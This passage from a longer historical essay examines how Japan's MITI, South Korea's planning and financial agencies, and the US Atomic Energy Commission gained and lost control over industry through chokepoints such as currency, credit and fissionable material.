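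At first, the main allocator was the Economic Stabilization Board, which the government created in 1946. It descended from the Cabinet Planning Board of 1937, the chief wartime planning agency. The economist Hiromi Arisawa conceived the best-known scheme of this period, "priority production". Officials sent scarce coal to the steel industry and the resulting steel back to the mines, which used it to rebuild and dig more coal. Tetsu Katayama, a Socialist prime minister, adopted the scheme in full in 1947. Miwa and Ramseyer quote the sociologist Bai Gao, who thinks the planning office became the most powerful economic bureaucracy in Japanese history.

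At first, the Stabilization Board gained more from the fall of the army and the conglomerates than the commerce ministry did. In 1947 the Board had existed for barely a year, though it had a wartime predecessor.

The commerce officials gained in a less visible way. In the confusion after the surrender, the Americans transferred to the bureaucracy some of the regulatory powers that business had defended throughout the war. This transfer did not depend on bargaining between firms and ministries. Dower reports a general view that the economic bureaucrats had more influence under the Americans than under Japan's own generals.

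### Currency, technology and credit

In 1949 the government reorganised the commerce ministry as MITI and gave it the trade functions of the Board of Trade, an occupation-era agency. The ministry's survival had been in some doubt, though the Americans were less of a threat to it than the Foreign Ministry and other domestic agencies. After 1952 MITI overshadowed the Foreign Ministry, which was a weaker competitor because Japan followed the United States so closely in diplomacy that there was little foreign policy to conduct.

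Japan enacted the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Control Law at the end of 1949. Exporters had to sell the foreign currency they earned to authorised banks, so a company could not save its own dollars to pay for machinery. The government then used a foreign exchange budget to set how much to spend on which imports. Johnson argues that in the years of rapid growth, whoever controlled this budget controlled the entire economy, and that currency allocation became MITI's decisive tool. Japan had kept some form of foreign exchange budget since 1937, before MITI existed, and did so until trade liberalisation in 1964.

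A law on foreign capital followed in 1950 and gave the government control over technology imports. This was a second chokepoint, because Japan bought virtually all the technology for its basic and fast-growing industries from abroad. Johnson says every purchase needed MITI's approval, and that the ministry often pressed the foreign seller to lower its royalties.

Companies also depended on loans. Before the war, about 66 percent of Japanese companies' capital was shareholders' equity rather than debt. By 1972 the figure was about 16 percent, compared with 52 percent in the United States when Johnson was writing. Large firms borrowed from the big city banks, which had lent so much that they relied on the Bank of Japan. The Bank of Japan lost a fierce struggle in the 1950s and became in effect an arm of the Ministry of Finance.

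That chain ended at the Finance Ministry, so credit gave MITI leverage only when the two ministries wanted the same thing. Industry's dependence on loans also began before the occupation. According to research by Eisuke Sakakibara and Yukio Noguchi that Dower cites, industry in 1931 raised about nine yen by issuing shares and other securities for every yen it borrowed from banks. By 1940 the two were equal, and in 1945 industry borrowed nine yen for every yen it raised from securities, almost exactly the ratio of the 1960s. These figures and Johnson's measure slightly different things, but most of the change seems to have happened while the army and the conglomerates were still strong.

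### A steelmaker asks for dollars

Suppose a steelmaker in the early 1950s wants to buy an American rolling mill and the patent rights needed to use it. This hypothetical example simplifies the procedure, but the powers in it are the ones Johnson describes.

The company needs dollars but cannot keep the ones it earns from exports, so it applies for an allocation. Because the budget is fixed, the officials compare its request with those of other firms that want to import ore, cotton or oil. They also consider whether the ministry wants to expand the steel industry and whether this is the right time to do so.

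The patent licence needs a separate approval. The officials may tell the American seller that the royalties are too high, and the seller has little choice but to listen, since every other Japanese buyer needs their approval too. MITI's control over imports weakened foreign sellers as well as Japanese buyers, so a company like the steelmaker could dislike the ministry's interference and still pay less because of it.

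Finally, the company needs yen, most of which it will borrow. A bank is more willing to lend for a project the government has approved, because an approved project is less likely to stall for lack of machinery.

An official may suggest that the company delay a second mill or leave one type of steel to a competitor. No law requires the company to agree, but it will need dollars again next year, and the same people will read its application. Johnson reports that firms that responded to the government's signals found it easier to get capital, tax breaks and approval for foreign technology. He also says that firms did not have to respond, and names Sony and Honda as companies that succeeded without strong government ties, though he adds that there are few others.

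Japan's dollar shortage had little to do with the fall of MITI's rivals. The country had lost its colonies and most of its merchant fleet, and it would have been short of dollars even if it had kept its army. But an army would have wanted some of those dollars for itself and could have demanded some for its suppliers, so its absence left fewer groups with a claim on them.

After June 1950 the American military bought large quantities of supplies from Japanese firms for the Korean War. In the bargaining model, a foreign buyer like this restores a firm's outside option. The firms grew richer, but they still needed permission to spend the dollars abroad, so the American military did much less to make them independent of the ministry than the Japanese army might have done.

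### Did the breakup of the conglomerates cause the gain?

In a 1975 essay, Johnson argued that the ministry could extend its control over industrial policy during the occupation because the Americans had dissolved the zaibatsu. His 1982 book centred its explanation of Japan's growth on the ministry's history. Dower puts more weight on rivals within the state. He writes that the end of the military and the Home Ministry removed two of the economic bureaucrats' strongest institutional rivals, and he describes the private sector's disadvantage as temporary.

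If the loss of the holding companies mattered most, MITI should have lost ground as the firms regrouped, which they did fairly soon. By 1955 companies affiliated with six large groups, three of them descended from the old Mitsui, Mitsubishi and Sumitomo conglomerates, held 23 percent of the assets of large corporations. Yet Dower places MITI at the height of its power in the 1950s and 1960s. This suggests that the loss of the army and the Home Ministry mattered more, since neither came back in its old form. It could also mean that the currency controls mattered more than either loss, because even a large group of companies needed the foreign currency that MITI controlled. Comparing the newer conglomerates, which had depended on military orders, with the older ones would help to tell these explanations apart. If the loss of the army mattered most, the newer conglomerates should have become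 more obedient than the older ones.

The war years fit neither explanation well. According to *America's Role in Nation-Building*, the bureaucracy was the only one of Japan's political elites whose power grew through both the war and the occupation. Its power therefore grew even while the army was at its strongest. Many of MITI's later tools also date from that time. The 1949 law continued currency controls first written down in the 1930s, and in the 1950s MITI revived many of the industry-specific laws the government had passed between 1934 and 1941. The fall of the ministry's rivals may explain why commerce officials no longer had to share these tools, but it cannot explain where the tools came from.

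Dower names other causes too. Economic chaos, which lasted almost until the end of the occupation, made people with technical knowledge hard to replace. Indirect rule gave career officials more real power, and the Americans' habit of giving orders from above made people more willing to accept direction from officials. Any of these could have strengthened MITI even if the conglomerates had stayed whole. Dower also warns against treating Japan as mainly a bureaucratic state, because big business and conservative politicians also played a large part in running it. Johnson himself accepted that MITI was not the only agency that mattered and that the state did not always prevail.

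### The ministry that was split up

The Ministry of Communications is a useful test of whether the fall of powerful rivals is enough to strengthen a ministry. Before the war it was responsible for post, telephones, shipping, electricity, aviation and radio, and it employed between 200,000 and 350,000 people in the 1930s and 1940s. The government dissolved it in 1943 and by the surrender had reduced what remained to an agency without a cabinet seat.

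Its officials began to recover their position almost at once. In December 1945 the government decided, without asking the Americans, to make the agency a ministry again. Alfred Hussey, an officer working on government reform at MacArthur's headquarters, learned of the plan from a newspaper and had it stopped. The Japanese side tried again in March 1946 with arguments chosen to appeal to Americans. Jirō Shirasu, who handled relations with the headquarters, wrote that militarist policy had forced the old ministry into a merger and that restoring it would serve the new democratic era.

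The Americans disagreed among themselves. Hussey wanted to keep communications out of politics and put them under a public corporation. John Maki, a political scientist in the same section, suspected that "entrenched bureaucrats" were trying to consolidate their position. His colleague Milton Esman also distrusted the bureaucracy, but saw no convincing reason to refuse. In June 1946 their chief, Courtney Whitney, approved the change, arguing that needless interference would damage the dignity of the Japanese government, on which the occupation relied. The communications officials won because the Americans were divided and Whitney thought a refusal would do more harm than good.

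Their success lasted three years. American engineers and managers studying why Japanese telephones lagged so far behind their own objected to one organisation running telephones, savings accounts and insurance. In July 1948 MacArthur wrote to the prime minister asking for a reorganisation. In 1949 the government split the ministry into one for posts and one for telecommunications, and in 1952 it turned the telecommunications ministry into a public corporation, Nippon Telegraph and Telephone. The posts ministry formally supervised the corporation but depended on it for staff who understood telecommunications. Kakuei Tanaka, who ran the posts ministry in 1957 and 1958 and later became prime minister, complained that communications ministers had once been first-class ministers but postal ministers were now third-class.

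The purge does not explain this, since none of the thirteen people from the communications ministry covered in one study of it lost his job. Nor does the fall of the army, the conglomerates and the Home Ministry, since communications officials lost the same rivals as MITI's did. But the communications ministry mainly ran its own services and had few permissions to withhold from private companies. The Americans also had a clear idea of how to run a telephone system without a ministry, but no comparable alternative for allocating scarce dollars.

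This history also weakens the common view that the bureaucracy came through the occupation largely unchanged. That view rests mostly on the continuity of personnel and the strength of the administration as a whole. Historians who disagree point to the many dismissals and to changes in the number and structure of ministries. Both sides can be right, because officials kept their careers while the ministries they worked for rose, shrank or disappeared. To test the claim about rivals, a statement about who gained power after 1945 has to name the ministry, because "the bureaucracy" is too general.

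### Did the controls work?

Miwa and Ramseyer dispute the story on different grounds. They argue that Japanese officials kept the controls that had failed during the war, and that American administrators with a background in Roosevelt's New Deal encouraged them. In their account the controls failed again: miners did not mine, firms did not produce, and farmers who sold anything sold it on the black market. In early 1949 voters overwhelmingly rejected the parties that supported controls, and Shigeru Yoshida's conservative government dismantled them. Miwa and Ramseyer conclude that the economy grew because of that choice and in spite of the occupation. They also reject the idea that the government planned the economy in the 1960s and 1970s.

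The black market is good evidence that the ministries were not strong in the first postwar years. Farmers who could sell elsewhere did so, and officials could not stop them. Dower and Johnson describe an increase in formal authority, but a good deal of the economy operated outside it during this period.

Production figures do not show whether the controls helped. The index of mining and manufacturing output in Johnson's book (1975 = 100) fell from 12.4 in 1944 to 2.2 in 1946, then rose to 3.6 in 1948. That rise of more than 60 percent came when priority production was at its height, which is why Johnson and others call the policy a success. But Japan had lost four-fifths of its output and had a lot of idle machinery to restart, so it might have recovered as fast or faster without the policy. Growth continued after Yoshida's election victory, and the index reached 8.4 in 1952, still only about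 two-thirds of its 1944 level.

The election was a less complete break than Miwa and Ramseyer suggest. The currency law of 1949 and the technology law of 1950 both came after it, under Yoshida, and the Stabilization Board had a successor, the Economic Planning Agency of 1955. The conservatives seem to have abolished much of the domestic rationing but kept control at the border. This would have helped MITI at the expense of the planners, because MITI's strength lay in trade. If so, MITI owed part of its rise to the election, which ended its rival's programme, as well as to anything MacArthur did.

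Much of the later argument is about growth, which is a separate question from power. The economist Hugh Patrick attributed Japan's growth mainly to private firms responding to fairly free markets, though he conceded that increases in labour and capital and their better use left more than 40 percent of it unexplained. Johnson thought that industrial policy might explain some of the rest. But an unexplained remainder is poor evidence for any particular cause, and Patrick may well be right about growth. MITI could still have had power over firms, because a ministry that refuses dollars to a promising company changes what the company does, even if the refusal is a mistake.

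Evidence that companies obeyed would be more relevant, and it is mixed. Johnson says that companies sometimes revolted against the government, and that these revolts were among the most sensational incidents of postwar politics but were too rare to be routine. Firms may have complied mostly when they had little to lose, as with the television stations that went off the air after midnight.

### West Germany without a surviving ministry

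West Germany went through many of the same shocks. The Allies disbanded the armed forces and broke up cartels and some of the largest companies, including the chemical group IG Farben. The Nazi Party disappeared, and the large industrialists were severely weakened. If losing an army and industrial giants were enough to produce a powerful economic ministry, West Germany should have developed one too.

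Germany's central government, however, had not survived. Four powers divided the country into zones and ruled them through military governments, and no West German state existed until 1949. The purge affected 2.5 percent of the population, compared with 0.29 percent in Japan, and reached deeper into the civil service, according to *America's Role in Nation-Building*. The occupiers still relied on German officials to rebuild government, first in towns and then in larger areas, and this work added to the officials' power. But there was no national ministry that still had its wartime files and staff and could take over the allocation of coal and currency.

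Economic policy in western Germany also took a different direction from Japan's. In June 1948 Ludwig Erhard, who directed economic administration in the American and British zones, lifted most price controls and much of the rationing during a currency reform. He and the economists around him thought the state should enforce competition and leave investment to firms. The West German parliament banned most cartels in 1957, and a new Federal Cartel Office began enforcing the ban in 1958.

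The comparison supports only the conclusion that the fall of the military and the breakup of large firms did not by themselves produce a ministry like MITI. It is also consistent with the view that an agency must survive the shock to benefit from it, but Germany and Japan differed in too many ways to establish that survival was the deciding factor. Erhard gave up the controls he had because he believed the economy would do better without them. He might have done the same at the head of a ministry with an unbroken history, and Japanese officials who shared his views might have let the currency budget lapse.

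Competition law alone does not explain the difference either, since the Americans had given Japan an antimonopoly law a decade before the German one. Yoshida's government is the closest thing to a test of Erhard's influence, because Yoshida also opposed economic planning and came to power with a mandate to end it. But he inherited ministries that had run economic controls since the 1930s. His government ended much of the rationing, and in the same year it passed the law that gave MITI control over imports.

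## How firms win back power from the agency that controlled them

MITI's hold on Japanese industry depended largely on its power to refuse firms foreign currency. In the 1950s, firms could rarely get it except through MITI. *Development state evolving* (Okazaki 2017) reports that 70 to 80 percent of the currency budget went to goods that needed a specific allocation, and that MITI divided this money among firms based partly on their exports and equipment.

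This kind of control can fade without anyone repealing it. The scarce resource may become plentiful, or firms may find another supplier or store enough to outlast a dispute. In the bargaining model, each of these raises the firm's outside option. A court or a foreign government can also make refusing worse for the agency, which lowers the agency's outside option.

In Japan, dollars became plentiful as exports grew. *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?* (Miwa and Ramseyer, 2002) cites figures showing that the unrestricted share of imports by volume rose from 44 percent in 1960 to 92 percent in 1963. Foreign governments hastened the change. According to the Japanese Ministry of Finance's *1960-1964*, European countries opened their trade faster than Japan had expected, and Japanese officials knew they would have to follow. The currency budget ended in 1964. The legal right to allocate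 currency lasted until 1979, though Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Postwar Japan* describes it as ineffective by then.

Some firms had found another source of funding much earlier. The Japan Development Bank, a state lender, offered shipping companies cheap loans that came with government controls. Sanko Steamship stopped taking them in the mid-1950s and raised its money privately. Miwa and Ramseyer report that Sanko's market value rose from 3.6 billion yen in 1964 to 514 billion in 1973, and that for years no company in the industry grew faster.

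### Honda and the Special Measures bill

MITI's officials saw that they were about to lose their main tool and tried to replace it with a law. They began with passenger cars. In May 1961, a month after Japan freed imports of trucks and buses, they proposed sorting manufacturers into three groups, according to Toyota's *Section 2. Motorization and Liberalization of Trade and Capital*. One group would mass-produce ordinary cars, another would make sports and luxury cars, and the third would make minicars, with two or three companies in each. The officials feared that an industry of many small producers could not survive competition from General Motors and Ford.

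The plan would have shut out any company that did not yet make cars. Honda, Japan's largest motorcycle maker, wanted to start making them. It showed a prototype sports car in October 1962, partly to establish itself before a law could pass, and put a car on sale a year later. Honda had rushed so much that it had to withdraw and redesign the car. Toyota and Nissan had the most to gain from the plan but stayed neutral because they disliked the amount of government involvement. By 1964 Japan had eleven passenger car makers, up from about five through most of the 1950s.

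MITI never sent a separate car bill to the Diet, the Japanese parliament. It relied instead on a broader Special Measures bill for designated industries, which went to the Diet in 1963. Under the bill, officials, companies and banks would have agreed on mergers and investment in industries such as cars, petrochemicals and special steels, with tax breaks and an exemption from the antimonopoly law. Keidanren, the main federation of large companies, wanted industry to coordinate itself, and the banks did not want officials involved in their lending. The governing party did not push the bill through, and it lapsed in 1964 without a vote.

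Naohiro Amaya, a MITI official whom Johnson quotes, thought the bill failed because it made explicit what everyone had long accepted as implicit. A simpler explanation is that companies had accepted guidance when it came with dollars, and MITI was now asking for the same obedience with much less to offer. MITI lacked legal authority over investment and mergers. Only the Diet could grant that, and the companies had at least as much influence there as the ministry did.

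### Sumitomo's coal

Demand for steel fell in 1965. In July the six largest producers agreed to limit their output to 90 percent of its level between the previous October and March. They asked MITI to endorse the limits, hoping this would protect them from antitrust prosecution and hold each company to the deal. Sumitomo Metals had invested heavily in new plant and exported more than the others, so it wanted the quotas to exclude exports. In November it stopped cooperating. Shigeru Sahashi, MITI's top official, announced that the ministry would restrict Sumitomo's imports of coking coal, and Sumitomo threatened to sue.

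Miwa and Ramseyer concluded from newspapers of the time that Sumitomo won, although most accounts, including Johnson's, say that it gave in. Their best evidence is that Sumitomo had two months' supply of coal in stock and planned to produce about 10 percent more steel than its quota. If MITI had allowed it only enough coal for the quota, the stock would have covered the extra steel for about twenty months. To exhaust the stock in six months, MITI would have had to cut the company's coal by a third. Sumitomo also said that it could import pig iron, which needed no permission. MITI kept allocating enough coal for the full quota.

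The settlement in January 1966 was mostly on Sumitomo's terms. The company had exceeded its quota for the last three months of 1965 by 88,000 tons, 55,000 of which it had exported. The industry disregarded the exports and took only the other 33,000 tons off Sumitomo's next quota. That August, with demand recovering, Sumitomo's president said the company would ignore any limits that continued into October, and MITI ended them within days.

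Miwa and Ramseyer are not neutral here, because they argue more broadly that Japanese bureaucrats never had the means to direct investment. The legal scholar Frank Upham, whose account they attack, reports that Sumitomo's president visited his competitors in December to promise future cooperation, and the company did give up 33,000 tons. But the tonnages are hard to reconcile with a defeat for Sumitomo. MITI had no legal power over steel production, so it used its control of coal imports instead, which was too weak to force a company that could wait. It still had that control only because the governing party needed votes in mining villages. MITI was also enforcing a cartel that the steelmakers had designed, which means it failed even with five of the six companies on its side.

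The oil refiner Idemitsu defied a similar cartel at about the same time. MITI pleaded with the company but made no threats, and had dropped the production limits by September 1966.

The courts later narrowed what MITI could do with the permits it still had. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court ruled that the ministry had acted illegally when it refused to let a group send industrial equipment to trade fairs in Beijing and Shanghai. MITI had refused because the shipment would break a Western embargo. The court held that the currency law let it consider only direct economic effects, which did not include the risk of American retaliation. In 1980 a court convicted oil companies of fixing prices in a cartel that MITI had helped them run. The Supreme Court upheld most of the convictions in 1984, so a firm could commit a crime by following the ministry's guidance.

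MITI may still have had power over firms before these defeats. Miwa and Ramseyer know of no case before 1965 in which it had threatened to use its currency powers to enforce an unrelated policy. They also point out that in cotton spinning it allocated currency by a formula based on each firm's registered spindles, and that by 1961 small firms with illegal spindles made nearly 15 percent of the industry's output. This is good evidence against the view that MITI could punish anyone at will, but weaker evidence against Okazaki's account, in which MITI tied allocations to exports and equipment. A firm that invests to qualify for more dollars has changed its plans because of the ministry, even if no official threatens it.

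### Mitsubishi finds an American partner

In the first half of the 1960s, Mitsubishi wanted to import passenger-car technology from Fiat, but the government would not support it. In May 1969, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries announced a partnership with Chrysler. According to Toyota, the two planned a joint venture, with Mitsubishi providing 65 percent of the capital and Chrysler 35 percent. The announcement surprised officials at MITI, who were then trying to gather the smaller car makers around Toyota and Nissan.

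Unlike in the steel dispute, MITI had the legal means to block the venture, because foreign investment in the car industry still required government approval. But Japan had exported 860,000 vehicles in 1969, 340,000 of them to the United States. American car makers argued that an industry of this size no longer needed protection, and a refusal would have given Washington a reason to restrict Japanese imports. MITI could still delay the venture, but a veto had become too risky.

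Chrysler first invested in Mitsubishi in 1971, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chrysler Sells Off Almost Half of Its Stake in Mitsubishi*. In 1989, before selling nearly half its stake, Chrysler held 21.8 percent, well short of the planned 35 percent. MITI had still lost on the issue that mattered to it, because Mitsubishi remained outside the two groups.

### South Korea takes over the banks

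The South Korean state had a stronger chokepoint than MITI because it controlled credit. In the 1950s President Syngman Rhee's government had sold its bank shares to private owners, including Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul. The largest businesses depended on Rhee's party for import licences and cheap currency, and funded its campaigns in return. Protests forced Rhee out in 1960.

Park Chung-hee, an army general, seized power in May 1961 and dissolved the National Assembly. His government arrested more than a dozen leading businessmen for "illicit accumulation of wealth" under Rhee. Lee was in Tokyo and came back in June to negotiate. Park released the men after they agreed to build factories the government wanted, and he later cut their fines sharply. But he kept their bank shares, and in 1962 he put the central bank under the Ministry of Finance. Within about a year the businessmen had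 lost their political patron and their own source of credit.

The agency that gained most was the Economic Planning Board, which Park created in July 1961 and put in charge of the national budget, the five-year plans and the approval of foreign loans. From 1963 its head was also deputy prime minister. The expectation that an agency must survive a shock to benefit from it is therefore too strict. The Board was new, but it took over functions and staff from existing ministries, much as Japan's Stabilization Board had done.

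The Board had power over companies but was still subject to Park. In 1973 he began a programme to build up steel, shipbuilding, chemicals and other heavy industries, which many of the Board's economists thought too ambitious. Park had a committee in the presidential office run it instead of the Board. The oversight model predicts this outcome when only one overseer remains.

### Cheap loans for exporters

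A "policy loan" was a bank loan that the government directed to a purpose it favoured, usually at a low rate. Most estimates put policy loans at 40 to 60 percent of bank lending in the 1970s, depending on which programmes they include. In the late 1960s, exporters paid about 6 percent annual interest, while ordinary bank customers paid more than 20 percent. Companies that could not borrow enough from banks went to the "curb market", a network of private moneylenders who charged 50 percent or more.

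A company that borrows 100 million won for a year pays at least 50 million won in interest on the curb market, but 6 million on an export loan. The saving can outweigh large losses on foreign sales, so the company has a strong reason to export even when customers at home would pay more. It also has a strong reason not to annoy the officials who influence its bank.

The government set annual export targets, down to individual products and companies, and Park reviewed the results at monthly meetings. A company could get an export loan almost automatically if it had a foreign buyer's letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay on delivery. This system was harder to cheat than one based on companies' own promises, because a foreign customer had to want the goods. Exports grew from about $40 million in 1961 to $10 billion in 1977.

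The curb market was a poor alternative to state-controlled credit, and in August 1972 Park nearly closed it. An emergency decree froze companies' debts to private lenders and let the companies repay over five years, after a three-year delay, at about 16 percent interest. Companies reported such debts equal to roughly a third of all outstanding bank credit. The decree rescued heavily indebted firms at the lenders' expense, but it also made companies more dependent on the government because it hurt the only large source of credit that the state did not control.

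### How the chaebol found their own money

The *chaebol*, family-controlled conglomerates such as Hyundai, Samsung and Daewoo, grew quickly on this credit. Alice Amsden calculated in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) that the combined sales of the ten largest rose from 15 percent of national output in 1974 to 67 percent in 1984. Sales count the same goods several times as they pass between companies, so these percentages overstate the ten groups' share of output, but the increase is still very large.

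Park's intelligence chief assassinated him in 1979. Under Chun Doo-hwan, the general who took over, economists from the Planning Board argued that directed credit had caused inflation and left factories idle. In 1982 the government abolished most preferential interest rates, so exporters paid about 10 percent, the same as other bank customers. It also sold its shares in the main commercial banks between 1981 and 1983, but it limited each owner to 8 percent and kept choosing the banks' presidents. The Board helped dismantle its own system partly out of conviction, as Erhard had done in West Germany.

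The more important change happened outside the banks, where the government allowed new insurers, securities firms and short-term finance companies. The chaebol owned many of them. These institutions held less than a third of the country's deposits in 1980 and more than half by 1990. The largest chaebol also sold bonds and shares to the public. Banks that took instructions from the government were no longer their only source of money.

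In 1985 the government could still destroy a conglomerate. At its direction, banks stopped honouring the cheques of Kukje, one of the ten largest groups, and then broke it up. Kukje was deep in debt, but many Koreans believed the government targeted it for giving too little to funds that Chun favoured. In 1993 the Constitutional Court ruled the government's part in the breakup unconstitutional.

By then the largest groups were bargaining openly with the government. Chung Ju-yung, Hyundai's founder, started his own political party in 1992, won 31 seats in the National Assembly and took 16 percent of the vote for president. Afterwards prosecutors charged him with using company money for his campaign, and Hyundai had trouble getting loans, so the government could still punish a group that defied it. Samsung did better in 1994. The trade ministry had opposed its plan to make cars because the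 country already had enough producers. Samsung proposed a factory in Busan, the political home of President Kim Young-sam, and the ministry dropped its opposition in December.

That same month Kim merged the Economic Planning Board with the Ministry of Finance. Kim, rather than the companies, chose to abolish the board. He wanted a smaller government, and five-year plans meant little to firms that made their own. The new ministry controlled the budget, taxes and financial policy, which gave it a wider formal jurisdiction than either predecessor, but it had much less say over what the chaebol built.

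### The crisis of 1997

If the state's control had faded because the conglomerates no longer needed its money, that control should have returned when they needed the money again. In 1997 several of them went bankrupt, foreign banks called in their loans, and the government turned to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Korean manufacturers owed about four times as much as their owners had invested. The institutions that had given the conglomerates their independence were also failing.

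A new agency, the Financial Supervisory Commission, opened in April 1998 under Lee Hun-jai. The government spent well over 100 trillion won on the financial system and became the main owner of several large banks, so the commission could press companies through their creditors. The commission required the biggest groups to cut their debts to twice their equity by the end of 1999. The banks proposed a list of companies to cut off from credit, but President Kim Dae-jung rejected it as too mild. In June 1998 they published a much tougher list of 55 companies, including 20 from the five largest groups.

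LG was the clearest case of a firm obeying against its own interest. The government wanted the large groups to swap businesses so that each would concentrate on fewer industries, and LG was to give its memory-chip company to Hyundai. LG refused. In December 1998 its creditors, under pressure from the commission, stopped new lending, and in January LG agreed to sell. The commission saved many firms, as Peltzman would have expected, but on conditions their owners hated, which fits the bargaining model better.

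Even at its strongest, the commission controlled only the sources of credit it had thought to restrict. When banks limited their lending in 1998, Daewoo got around the commission for a while by selling bonds and short-term notes to investment funds. The commission then capped how much of any group's debt the funds could hold, and Daewoo collapsed in the summer of 1999 in one of the largest corporate failures in history.

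The commission's leverage did not last. The government repaid the IMF in August 2001 and began selling its bank shares. Manufacturers' debts fell to about twice their equity in 2000 and roughly equalled it by 2004. Samsung and Hyundai Motor could pay for most of their investment from profits. The commission remained a serious regulator of banks, but it no longer told conglomerates which businesses to keep.

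### Why control faded

The sociologist Peter Evans argued in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995) that states like South Korea's undermine their own control by succeeding. Officials help to create large, competent companies, which then need less help and have more to bargain with. Much of the evidence fits this argument. Sumitomo's new plant and foreign sales gave it the confidence to defy its quota, Honda entered the car industry after succeeding in motorcycles, and the chaebol bought their finance companies with profits from state-backed growth. The state's return to control in 1998 also fits, because the firms had lost their strength by then. Mitsubishi fits less well, since it wanted Chrysler as a partner partly because its car business was too weak to compete with Toyota and Nissan on its own.

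Democratisation only partly explains how firms won back power. Japan had elected governments throughout the period when MITI lost power. By the time South Korea held its first free presidential election in many years, in 1987, the government had ended most preferential rates and the chaebol had bought finance companies. The 1998 commission served an elected president and still forced LG to sell. But democracy did make it harder for the government to punish firms, as the Kukje ruling shows, and it gave Chung a way to fight back that he would not have had under Park.

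Foreign pressure clearly mattered in Japan, where it helped to end the currency budget and made it dangerous to refuse Chrysler. But its effect is hard to separate from Evans's explanation, since the Americans demanded access to the Japanese car market because Japanese car makers had become successful. In South Korea, foreign pressure helped the firms before 1997 by encouraging the government to open its financial markets, but it helped the state afterwards, when the IMF's conditions strengthened the new supervisor against the conglomerates.

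Estimates of how long strong control lasted depend on how it is measured. Measured by control of a chokepoint, it lasted about fourteen years in Japan, from the currency law of late 1949 to the freeing of most imports by 1963. Johnson reports that MITI itself called roughly 1935 to 1955 its golden era, which would put the decline earlier and most of the strong years before the ministry took that name. Dower places the height of its power in the 1950s and 1960s, which would put the decline later. In South Korea, strong control lasted between twenty and twenty-five years from 1961, probably because credit stayed scarce for longer than dollars had in Japan and the state owned most of the banks. The second period of strong control, after the crisis, lasted three to five years.

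## Atomic energy in the United States: a civilian monopoly taken from the army

Japan's army no longer existed when civilian ministries took over what it had controlled, but the American army had just won a war when it lost control of atomic energy. Through the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, it had controlled nearly everything to do with atomic energy in the United States. Congress gave the project's plants, laboratories and secrets to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission started with far more legal authority over its field than MITI ever had, and it lasted 28 years.

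### Two bills, each with a commission

The army's own proposal for controlling atomic energy after the war included a commission, although the usual story is that the army tried to keep control and the scientists who had built the bomb persuaded Congress to give it to civilians. The War Department began planning for peacetime in 1944, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced its draft bill in October 1945. The bill provided for part-time commissioners and an administrator to run the daily work, and it allowed military officers to hold these posts. *The May-Johnson Bill*, part of a history of the Manhattan Project, reports that General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, testified that the commission needed sweeping powers because only government control could prevent misuse.

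Many scientists at the project's sites in Chicago and Oak Ridge, Tennessee, thought the bill would leave the military in charge of research. They also objected to its penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for security violations. In November 1945 they formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists to campaign for civilian control, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016). But their colleagues Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had misgivings.

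Senator Arthur Vandenberg delayed the bill with a procedural manoeuvre, and President Truman withdrew his support. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator, became chairman of a special committee and introduced a replacement bill on 20 December. It provided for full-time civilian commissioners and gave them custody of the weapons. Groves thought that its security provisions were too weak, that the military's role was too small, and that eminent people would not take full-time posts, according to *The McMahon Bill*, from the same history.

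In February 1946 the press reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which made Groves's case easier to argue. With his encouragement, Vandenberg proposed an amendment creating a military committee to watch over the commission. An early version covered anything related to national defence, but after a public outcry Vandenberg narrowed it to military applications. Truman signed the McMahon bill on 1 August.

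The scientists did worse on secrecy than on civilian control. McMahon's first draft would have let basic scientific information circulate freely, but Congress dropped that section before passing the bill, according to Y-12's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*. Under the final law, someone who disclosed secrets to help a foreign nation could go to prison for twenty years. If the intent was to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death. The fines were lower than in the May-Johnson bill, but the maximum sentences were much harsher than the ten years in prison that the scientists had protested against.

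### An "island of socialism"

The commission took over on 1 January 1947. Under the U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, it controlled four things that any atomic industry would need:

- **Fissionable material.** The commission owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, including whatever anyone produced later. It could distribute small amounts for research or medicine, but it kept the title. A company could mine uranium ore, but needed a licence to transfer it.
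- **Production plants.** Only the commission could own a plant capable of making enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Smaller research facilities were exempt.
- **Patents.** Nobody could patent an invention useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, and the Act revoked existing patents of this kind, with compensation. For other atomic inventions, the commission could make the owner license them at a reasonable royalty.
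- **Information.** "Restricted data" meant all data on atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. The definition made no exception for what a private researcher discovered without government help.

These rules also bound the army, because the Act defined a "person" to include any agency of the United States except the commission. The War Department, like private companies, could not own production plants, but the president could authorise the armed forces to make weapons.

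James Newman, a lawyer who helped McMahon's committee draft the Act, later called atomic energy an "island of socialism" in a free-enterprise economy. American companies owned most of the country's power stations and chemical works, but the state owned the nuclear fuel, the atomic plants and much of the knowledge about atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, wrote in an article after he resigned in 1950 that "no Soviet industrial monopoly is more completely owned by the state" (quoted in Mazuzan and Walker, *Controlling the Atom*, 1984).

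Some of the most conservative members of Congress had championed this monopoly. Mazuzan and Walker attribute this to the project's wartime origins and to fear of the Soviet Union. Eugene Millikin, a Republican senator from Colorado, spoke for ninety minutes in favour of the strict patent rules when the two chambers were reconciling their bills. Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition* gives a less flattering explanation, linking his position to a financial interest in a competing fuel. Millikin himself argued that only these rules would protect the secrecy the rest of the bill required. By Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, his investments could be a motive, but they do not show that he acted on it or that the Act would otherwise have been different.

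Not all the patent rules were meant to keep companies out. In a February 1946 letter to McMahon, held by the Truman Library, Truman supported compulsory licensing so that private developers could use atomic devices widely and inventors would still earn royalties.

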